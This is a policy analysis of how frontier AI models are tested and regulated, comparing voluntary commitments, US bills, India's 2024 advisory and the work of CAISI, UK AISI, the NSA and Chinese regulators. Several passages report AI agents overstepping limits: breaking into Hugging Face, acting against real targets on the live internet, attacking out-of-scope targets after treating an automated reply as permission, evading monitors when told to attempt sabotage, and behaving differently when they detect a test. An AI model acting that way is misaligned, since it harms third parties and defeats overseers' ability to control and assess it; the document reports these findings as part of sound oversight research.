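The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises four commitments. Each company agrees to:

- monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking or gaining access they should not have;
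- keep an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes faults;
- let an independent external auditor assess the controls;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the process and receive reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord's four commitments do not include giving the government a model or holding back one that fails a test. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law "over time", and Trump described the arrangement as "self-policing". Only six companies signed, although the accord's language covers everyone who trains or deploys frontier models.

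### The argument for leaving tests to developers

Developers know their models better than outsiders do and have far more computing power to test them. OpenAI's red team could read Astra's written reasoning and the private rules behind its safeguards, so it could see why an attack had failed and adjust the next one. One part of the automated red-teaming took an estimated 200,000 hours of work by an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, or almost 23 years on a single chip. CAISI, which receives $10 million a year according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, could hardly repeat the effort for every frontier model.

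This is a good reason to have developers carry out the tests, but a weaker reason to make them optional. A law can require a company to do the testing itself, as Article 17 of China's Interim Measures does. It can also require the company to show its private records to an inspector.

Speed is a better argument for voluntary testing. Tests of frontier models go out of date quickly, as OpenAI found when Astra got full marks on ExploitBench. The company had a replacement ready before the launch, and took less than two months to turn the Hugging Face incident into a new test. It also decided to retire two of its three tests of advanced biological design and introduced three new ones that use unpublished laboratory data. Governments have moved more slowly. American agencies published their practices for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in three months after it happened, and China's national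 standard for chatbot tests appeared well over a year after its rules took effect.

But voluntary testing also lets a company change its rules as quickly as its tests. On 18 August, while it was still assessing Astra, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It presented the revision as strengthening the framework, and the controls it had just introduced were stricter than the old ones, but no outside body has to approve the next version.

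Supporters also argue that voluntary testing protects against political interference. Chinese officials can withhold a filing number because they dislike how a chatbot answers political questions. Executive Order 14409 gives American officials no comparable veto, so a president who disliked a company or its chatbot's answers could not use the order to block a launch. This protection matters more for chatbots than for most products because much of what they produce is speech.

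Declining to create a licensing power protects developers only partly from government interference, because officials can still use other laws or apply pressure in private. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order and a two-week restricted rollout of GPT-5.6, both in the summer of 2026. She thinks the laboratories probably cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them.

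Developers may also be more open with testers who cannot punish them. Developers have given CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards removed, and OpenAI had a strong interest in learning of ChatGPT Agent's flaws before an attacker found them. A company that feared a ban might share only what the law required. But nobody has tested this claim directly, and Chinese providers do hand over keyword lists and test questions because the CAC requires it.

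Astra is probably the best evidence that a developer will restrain itself without a law. OpenAI rated its own product at the highest level of danger, delayed part of the work and withheld abilities that customers would have paid for. But its agents had broken into another company only weeks earlier, and the White House was already preparing its own tests, so a less closely watched developer might have behaved differently.

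### The company as judge of its own product

The people who recommended and approved Astra's release all worked for OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in the launch. They applied a standard, "sufficiently minimize", that has no fixed meaning. An outsider who thinks they got it wrong cannot appeal the decision or read the full Safeguards Report.

Critics therefore want evidence that people outside the company can check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

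Defenders can reply that others checked OpenAI's judgement, since Irregular, SecureBio, UK AISI and the four red-teaming firms all examined the model or its safeguards. The company also published unfavourable results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. On 9 September the company added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected a set of health scores after finding a mistake in how it had run the test.

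These checks make the published results more trustworthy, but they give outsiders no say in the decision. OpenAI chose the testers, set the severity criteria for the red-teaming firms and picked the release date. The external auditors in the September accord will not change this, because a company whose controls work properly may still decide to take a risk that others would reject.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a careful company can fall behind a hastier rival. Developers could agree to slow down, but American competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and it thinks the regular meetings under the accord may raise the same concern. A legal requirement would bind all the companies without an agreement between them. Voluntary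 testing does not solve this problem well, except where customers or investors reward the more careful company.

### Secret criteria and favouritism

De Mooy accepts that the government has good reason to review frontier models before release, but objects that it does so without published rules. Because the threshold for coverage is classified, a developer cannot predict whether its next model will be covered. About 100 organisations have early access to models, and the government has not published how it chose them. A developer that disagrees with a finding has no defined way to appeal. Under those conditions, officials could favour a friendly company, and a company they treated badly would struggle to prove it.

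The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that businesses chosen as trusted partners would gain a commercial advantage over their competitors through early access to the most capable models. It also notes that the order gives the leading role to an intelligence agency, the NSA. Foreign developers may hesitate to submit a model to the agency, since their own governments could regard that as a security risk.

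A published cyber benchmark would show attackers which abilities the NSA considers most useful, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but she points out that export-control rules solved a similar problem for encryption. The government published the key lengths at which the rules applied, so companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods secret.

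Defenders of the order can also reply that a developer who distrusts the process may stay out of it, but that may be hard in practice. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary frameworks with wide participation to become a standard everyone has to meet, and warns that companies that refuse may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. The risk of favouritism also grows when the public hears less about the tests, and by the autumn CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations.

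De Mooy proposes a fixed maximum period for each review, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. She also wants written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and with what outcome. The White House could adopt some of this without making participation compulsory. For example, it could publish the yearly figures and the general categories of ability that trigger a review without revealing how the NSA tests a model. An enforceable right of appeal would probably need legislation, because under section 5(c) the order creates no right that a company could enforce against the government in court.

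## The case for compulsory review outside China

Voluntary testing leaves the final decision on a release with the company that built the model. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, asked for a law that would let the US government overrule the developer's decision. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed.

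Developers had asked for similar rules before. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, before worries about overregulation took hold in Washington.

### Amodei's proposal

Until then, Anthropic had mainly asked lawmakers for transparency rules. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless work and missed the real risks. He says Anthropic learned from its own Responsible Scaling Policy that 95% of the effort of complying with a fixed list of requirements can easily go to items that hardly matter.

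He thinks the evidence changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He believes biological risks may follow soon.

Under his proposal, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing would go to a qualified outside tester, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tester would assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable, but only on those four grounds. The law would need protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The essay does not specify the computing threshold or define an unacceptable risk.

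Amodei went further on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his additions included evaluators with "employee-like access" inside each company and safety thresholds that a developer must meet before it advances its models. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed voluntary efforts such as the White House accord but argued that a single company breaking its promises is enough to endanger the public. This is the best reason for compulsion, because under a voluntary system the public's safety depends on the least careful developer.

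Campaigners had made a similar case in September in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. They wanted the government to set binding standards and complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. Senator Adam Schiff drew a parallel with social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), writing that Congress had left those companies to regulate themselves and had failed.

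The summer's incidents only partly support this case. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a review limited to public releases would not have prevented the break-in. The letter's signatories seem to have recognized this, since they also asked for examination before internal deployment.

### What aviation and medicines regulators can measure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer of a large passenger aircraft must show that the structure can bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and that a full cabin can empty within 90 seconds through half the exits. Any system failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours.

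Engineers calculate the figure from the known failure rates of parts, rather than by flying a prototype for a billion hours, and they duplicate the parts that matter most. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, so examiners look for anything the two computers share, such as a power supply.

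AI testers cannot do this calculation because they have no failure rates for the parts of a neural network. A chatbot's trained refusals and its filters are also not independent layers, since a request clever enough to get past one is more likely than usual to get past the other. If each layer stops 99% of harmful requests, more than one in 10,000 may therefore get through. Attackers, unlike the storms an aircraft must withstand, also search deliberately for requests that get past both layers.

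Medicines are a closer match, because regulators rely on trials to approve some drugs without fully understanding how they work. Researchers decide in advance which outcome to measure, then randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment and compare the results. Trials can miss rare harms, as chatbot tests can, so regulators keep monitoring a drug after approving it.

AI testers can borrow part of this method. They can give one group of volunteers a chatbot and another group only a search engine, then compare how well each group completes a laboratory task. But they cannot let anyone finish a biological weapon, so they must measure a substitute, such as answers to expert questions. Astra's score on OpenAI's biological-threat questions does not measure the probability that someone will cause an epidemic. Astra can also detect that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do.

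Some of the four risks on Amodei's list are much easier to test for than others. Hacking is the easiest, because a model either breaks into a given system or does not, although a more patient attacker might succeed where a few days of testing failed. Loss of control is probably the hardest. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. That is a reason to want audits, but it also means auditors will understand less of what they see.

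These gaps do not defeat the case for compulsory testing. In 1938, after an untested medicine had killed more than 100 people, the United States began requiring proof that a drug was safe before it could be sold. It did not require proof that a drug worked until 1962. Congress did not wait for modern trial methods in either case, and it need not wait for perfect tests of chatbots. The gaps do weaken the case for a fixed pass mark. A regulator that can measure hacking well but loss of control poorly can fairly require both sets of tests, but it should not present a pass as proof that a model is safe.

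Amodei also fears that AI-designed medicines will jam the drug approval system, which typically takes seven or eight years to approve a drug in the United States and Europe. He wants regulators to loosen some drug rules while Congress creates new ones for AI because, he argues, AI's dangers are novel and arrive quickly. But if frontier models were reviewed like drugs, the office approving them would face the same flood of work, from products that change much faster.

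### What the American bills would require

Three of the bills before Congress in December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system for advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues. They are the MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released its text as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

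The table lists these three alongside the American AI Security Act from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler and a draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers. It also includes a federal framework examined in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), because the framework directly addresses what happens when a government tester is late.

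| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers review | Time limits and late reviews | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Tests come before deployment; most duties start 18 months after enactment | Set safety standards, block a release, order an emergency halt |
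| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Release of an advanced model | Release waits for approval | Refuse approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Developer's size and computing, in the July text | Yearly audits, in the July text | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal standards |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | First release of a covered model | Review comes before release | Require access to the model and review it |
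| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Periodic evaluation of the developer and its models | Evaluators report an imminent danger within 72 hours | Block release or use, with a court order |
| Framework examined by the Institute for Security and Technology | CAISI | Release of a frontier model | Developer may release if CAISI misses the deadline | Evaluate, but not block |

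The most important difference is that a licensing law such as MONITOR keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, whereas a power to block lets the model go out unless they act in time. Under licensing, delay therefore hurts the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the framework it examined would be limited by CAISI's capacity to keep pace with every frontier release. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

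SAFE comes closest to that suggestion, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three Commerce Department bills. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues object mainly that most of the bill would not apply until 18 months after signing, which would be September 2028 if Trump signed it in March 2027. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost at once.

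The FRONTIER Act leaves more to the developer. In the July text, published by Rep. Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), outside verifiers look at a company's own safety framework, its governance, and how it monitors and reduces risk. An auditor could find that a company follows its framework without deciding whether the framework is strict enough.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework, not yet a bill, for bank-style charters under which high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Boards would have to include union and public-interest members, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would establish a framework for testing frontier models before deployment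 but keep incident reporting voluntary. They also cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a new watchdog to vet models, based on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented proposals Anthropic had been making since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

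Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a release only if it obtained a court order and the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Automated AI research, the fourth risk in Amodei's essay, would not be grounds for stopping a release.

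The July version of FRONTIER uses the same figures in its definition of catastrophic risk, but requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". Anthropic's draft requires it to be "imminent", which is much harder to show before release, when nobody outside the company has used the model. A tester might show that a chatbot can give a novice most of the steps to make a pathogen, but be unable to show that an attack is about to happen.

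Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Whether it would make this harder depends on which existing powers the new law displaced. The draft sets a high bar for stopping a model, with a judge and a narrow list of dangers, to make it hard for a president to punish a company he disliked. Amodei's November proposals are stricter than the October draft in several ways. For example, the draft would override some state laws, whereas in November he asked for federal minimum requirements that states could exceed.

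### India's permission rule of March 2024

India briefly tried something close to licensing. On 1 March 2024 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory to online platforms. The ministry told anyone offering an "under-testing" or unreliable AI model to Indian users to get the government's explicit permission first and to label the model's possible errors. It gave platforms 15 days to report what they had done to comply.

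Start-up founders and investors protested at once. Within three days Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, said that the permission requirement applied only to large platforms and not to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that still required labels but no longer required permission.

The episode is a precedent for a democracy asking companies to get approval before release, but it is a poor test of whether approval works. The ministry had no testing body ready, had published no criteria for a reliable model, and acted through an advisory whose legal force was doubtful. A company that wanted to comply could not have known what to submit. The American bills at least name a tester and give it a legal basis.

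India's experience also gives some support to fears of political control. The advisory came about a week after Google's Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Chandrasekhar said the answer broke Indian law. A general election was weeks away, and the government also told platforms in the advisory not to let their models threaten the integrity of the electoral process.

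### Capture by large companies

Compulsory review could end up serving the companies it is meant to control. Those companies have the most experts and the most money for lobbying, and Anthropic has already written a bill. In aviation, for example, the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

SAFE's sponsors want to guard against capture by placing government evaluators inside the companies. "No industry gets to police itself," Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's announcement. Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, described it as bringing in an outside set of eyes. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verifiers, so their protection against capture depends on how strictly the government supervises those verifiers. SAFE reduces the risk of capture but doesn't remove it, because government evaluators who work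 beside a company's staff every day may also come to share its outlook.

### Political misuse

Officials who can block a model on safety grounds could use that power to punish its maker. The nineteen-day restriction on Anthropic's models shows how much power they already have. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates Amodei's essay to 11 June and says that the next day the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The timing does not prove that the essay caused the order.

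Supporters of legislation can cite this example too, because the department acted under export-control powers that Congress had not designed for reviewing chatbots. A new law could define the grounds for a halt and give the developer a hearing. Amodei would limit officials to four risks, and SAFE's sponsors promise due process and confine their emergency power to a "serious and immediate danger". But a new law would protect developers only if it also restricted the older powers, since an administration could otherwise choose to use those instead.

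### Competition with China

President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. According to InfoCom, Amodei responds by proposing to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres. American companies would then keep their lead and have time to develop models more carefully.

His reply depends on how well the export controls work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped supply restricted chips to China.

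China also makes its own companies wait for approval, but only before they open a service to the public, so they can train and use stronger models internally while they wait. An American review limited to public release would likewise delay sales more than research. SAFE would also cover internal deployment, so the objection is stronger against SAFE than against a bill like MONITOR.

### Small and open-weight developers

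Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, wants one national standard. Schruers warns that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses and could drive some services out of a state. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from adding certain duties. The newest bills let stronger state laws stand, so they would do less to address his complaint.

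Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress could create a common standard by matching the strongest state protections, without a broad ban on state law. Representative Scott Peters, quoted by Representative Obernolte's office, described FRONTIER as a targeted bill that would replace a "fifty-state patchwork".

Sponsors also try to spare small companies through size thresholds. An analysis of the original FRONTIER Act on the forum LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, explains how they work:

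- A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, must also publish a safety framework, register and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- A third category, for "very large" developers, sits above these two.

A start-up that adapts someone else's model would fall well below these thresholds. Under Jayapal's charter plan, however, even an AI company worth less than $1 billion would need a charter from a new federal authority.

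Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for a chatbot that its developer can switch off. Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a dangerous release, but nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have already downloaded. Testing also demands more of their developers, who cannot rely on filters that users are free to remove. Thresholds based on revenue may miss these models, because a free download might earn its developer nothing. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, would apply only if an operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast.

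Some critics consider all of this too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. A new group called Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt all frontier development. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

### Prospects in the new Congress

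None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bills not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

FRONTIER had seemed the most likely to pass. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and thought a combined AI bill could reach a vote in December. Trahan then issued her revision without him, although the two are still talking. By 26 November she had published a summary but no bill text. SAFE is now the only one of the three Commerce Department bills with a Republican sponsor.

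The Senate has not agreed on a bill either. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Opponents blocked a separate bill for an AI Safety Board on 29 September, the day of the White House accord.

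The November elections improved the odds of compulsory review in the United States. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, and in a September poll reported by AP, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Purser thinks the next Congress has "real dealmaking potential", partly because new state laws are putting pressure on Washington.

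Even if they all agreed, a Democratic majority would need four Republican senators to pass most bills, because getting past a filibuster takes 60 votes. If Trump vetoed the result, an override would take 67 senators and, with every member voting, 290 representatives, so Democrats would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both the scope and the timing of any law as uncertain.

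Democrats also disagree among themselves, including on whether federal rules should override state ones. Some want a special committee on AI, while others who are about to chair existing committees have lobbied to keep control of the subject. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, also opposes a new committee. But WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that he told reporters he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. A bill limited to catastrophic risk, with compulsory tests and a narrow power to block releases, probably has a better chance of passing than a full licensing system.

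## Who carries out the tests

If Congress makes testing compulsory, it will also have to choose the testers. Sponsors of the current bills disagree about whether to use government evaluators, private organisations or the NSA.

The table compares five kinds of tester and gives each of the two government institutes its own row. Independence here means freedom from the developer and from politicians with an interest in the result. Accountability means outsiders can learn what the tester did and challenge it.

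| Tester | Skill | Access to the model | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | High | Complete | None | Answers to its board; chooses most of what it publishes |
| Hired outside evaluators | High in narrow fields, with few staff | Set by contract, sometimes deep | Partial, because the developer controls access and may pay | Often publish, subject to redactions |
| CAISI (United States) | Good, but with a small budget | By agreement, often with safeguards reduced | Good towards developers, weak towards the White House | Has stopped publishing its evaluations |
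| UK AISI | High | By agreement | Good, although developers can refuse access | Publishes results, limits and its own mistakes |
| Intelligence agencies (the NSA) | Probably high in hacking, unproven in public elsewhere | By agreement now; compulsory under Gottheimer's bill | Good towards developers, but part of the executive | Mostly secret |
| The CAC, its provincial offices and contractors | Hard to judge from outside | The provider's file and working test accounts | Officials serve state policy; the provider pays its contractor | Publishes acceptances but not refusals |

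### Developers and the evaluators they hire

A developer has every version of its model, the training records and more computing power than any outsider. It also profits from the release.

A developer's own staff may see a slightly better-behaved model than the public does. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied what it told them about who was using them. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the users appeared to be an AI company's employees, though the average effect was small. Older models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned recognising the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

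Outside evaluators tend to specialise. SecureBio tests models for biological risks, Irregular tests them for hacking, and Apollo Research checks whether they secretly work against their developers. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4 and lets the testers use their own methods.

Some evaluators get access to much more than the finished chatbot. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and private information on how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved, so readers could not check everything METR knew.

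Payment is a problem even for evaluators with good access. Most evaluators are nonprofits, and in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay for their work. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that anyone evaluating a laboratory from inside should have no other significant business with it.

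Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but it still has a reason to keep a business partner happy. Funding audits through a levy on all developers, and having someone other than the developer choose the auditor, would weaken that incentive.

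Auditors also lack a common standard for a rigorous audit, and there are too few of them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. People with those skills can earn much more building models.

### CAISI

By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on models with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI also runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from across government that a private evaluator could not easily assemble. According to NIST, these experts regularly comment on the evaluations.

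CAISI has found flaws that developers missed, including two in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed in 2025. But the Associated Press describes CAISI as tiny, says staff have left, and puts its $10 million budget at about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, UK AISI.

Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had worked for Anthropic and OpenAI, and had given up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to take the job.

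Officials had some reason to worry about Burns, a former Anthropic employee, judging the company's models and those of its rivals. But Burns had already removed the obvious financial conflict. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and a government that rules them out for past employment will struggle to find qualified testers.

Chris Fall resigned as director of CAISI after three months. On 21 July, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would also run CAISI for the time being. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

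CAISI has no law of its own, so an administration can rename it, as has happened twice, or give it new priorities. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

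Supporters of the move think it could bring CAISI more attention and money. Critics fear that political staff will soften or suppress its findings. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening, because the centre has stopped publishing its evaluations. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

### UK AISI

UK AISI also depends on developers for access, but it publishes enough for outsiders to judge its work. On 1 December it released results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built with the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

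The median successful run cost $429 for Astra and $168 for its successor. At those prices, people who can build a realistic test are probably scarcer than the computing power to run it.

UK AISI also listed reasons to be careful with this result. The network had no human defenders and was smaller and simpler than most real ones. A configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than the testers intended, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards.

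In a more serious failure, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. This happened in ten of the 122 runs of one hacking evaluation, which the institute ran across several models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Sol took the other two. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published these figures. On 1 October it described security changes it had made, and on 23 October it published an investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour.

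The incident reflects poorly on the institute's safety precautions but well on its openness. It also means that a law that gives dangerous models to government testers should require the testers to follow security rules too.

### What UK AISI found in Astra

On release day, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's decoy test, Astra had never attacked a forbidden target. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI published a result that complicated OpenAI's account.

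UK AISI tested Astra before its public release. It gave Astra, Sol and the older GPT-5.5 a security exercise in a simulation, where they could not reach live systems, and turned off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity. It then counted the runs in which each model completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software other people rely on, against a target outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

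Unclear instructions might have explained some of these attacks, so UK AISI rewrote the instructions to explicitly limit the scope to the listed, local parts of the environment. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

Astra often requested permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply probably didn't come from a person. A human supervisor could have refused, so the 29.2% rate may overstate the danger where someone reads and answers such requests.

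UK AISI considered simulation awareness the main limit on its findings. A model that notices signs of a simulation may do things it would avoid on a real network, or avoid things it would do there. The institute concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents that Astra might attempt such an attack outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block it. The 29.2% rate comes from one exercise with those safeguards off, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter the behaviour.

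OpenAI's result and UK AISI's can both be correct, because a model may learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target and still attack another. OpenAI based its decoy test on the Hugging Face incident, and on 9 September it clarified in the system card how the test related to Astra's training. UK AISI used a different exercise and found a weakness that OpenAI's test had missed. UK AISI also warned that testers still have no reliable way to anticipate failures that no earlier model has shown.

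The public learned of this result 25 days after the launch.

### Intelligence agencies

The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems and protects American ones, so it should be well qualified to judge whether a model has dangerous hacking abilities. It has published nothing that would let outsiders compare its AI testing with that of CAISI or UK AISI. Its experience is less relevant to biological risks, or to the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

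Developers can refuse the government access under Executive Order 14409 but cannot opt out of the NSA's classification. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, points out in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* that the agency uses a classified benchmark that developers can neither see nor contest.

Gottheimer's bill would also require developers to give the NSA information about a model's training, safety tests and planned deployment, according to MeriTalk. The information would help the agency avoid repeating the developers' work, and might reveal dangers that a test of the finished model would miss.

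An intelligence agency would test chatbots in secret. Congress's intelligence committees can question the NSA in private, but customers, independent scientists and rival developers could not check its conclusions.

### How China divides the work

In China, the provider or its contractor does most of the publicly described testing, including the tests behind the assessment report. In a 2024 technical document, China's national cybersecurity standards committee allowed providers to assess themselves or hire an outside organisation. A provider's contractor has much the same conflict of interest as an American auditor paid by the company it examines.

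Officials also test the product through the provider's test accounts. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that local CAC officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot with batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects. The officials also reviewed training data.

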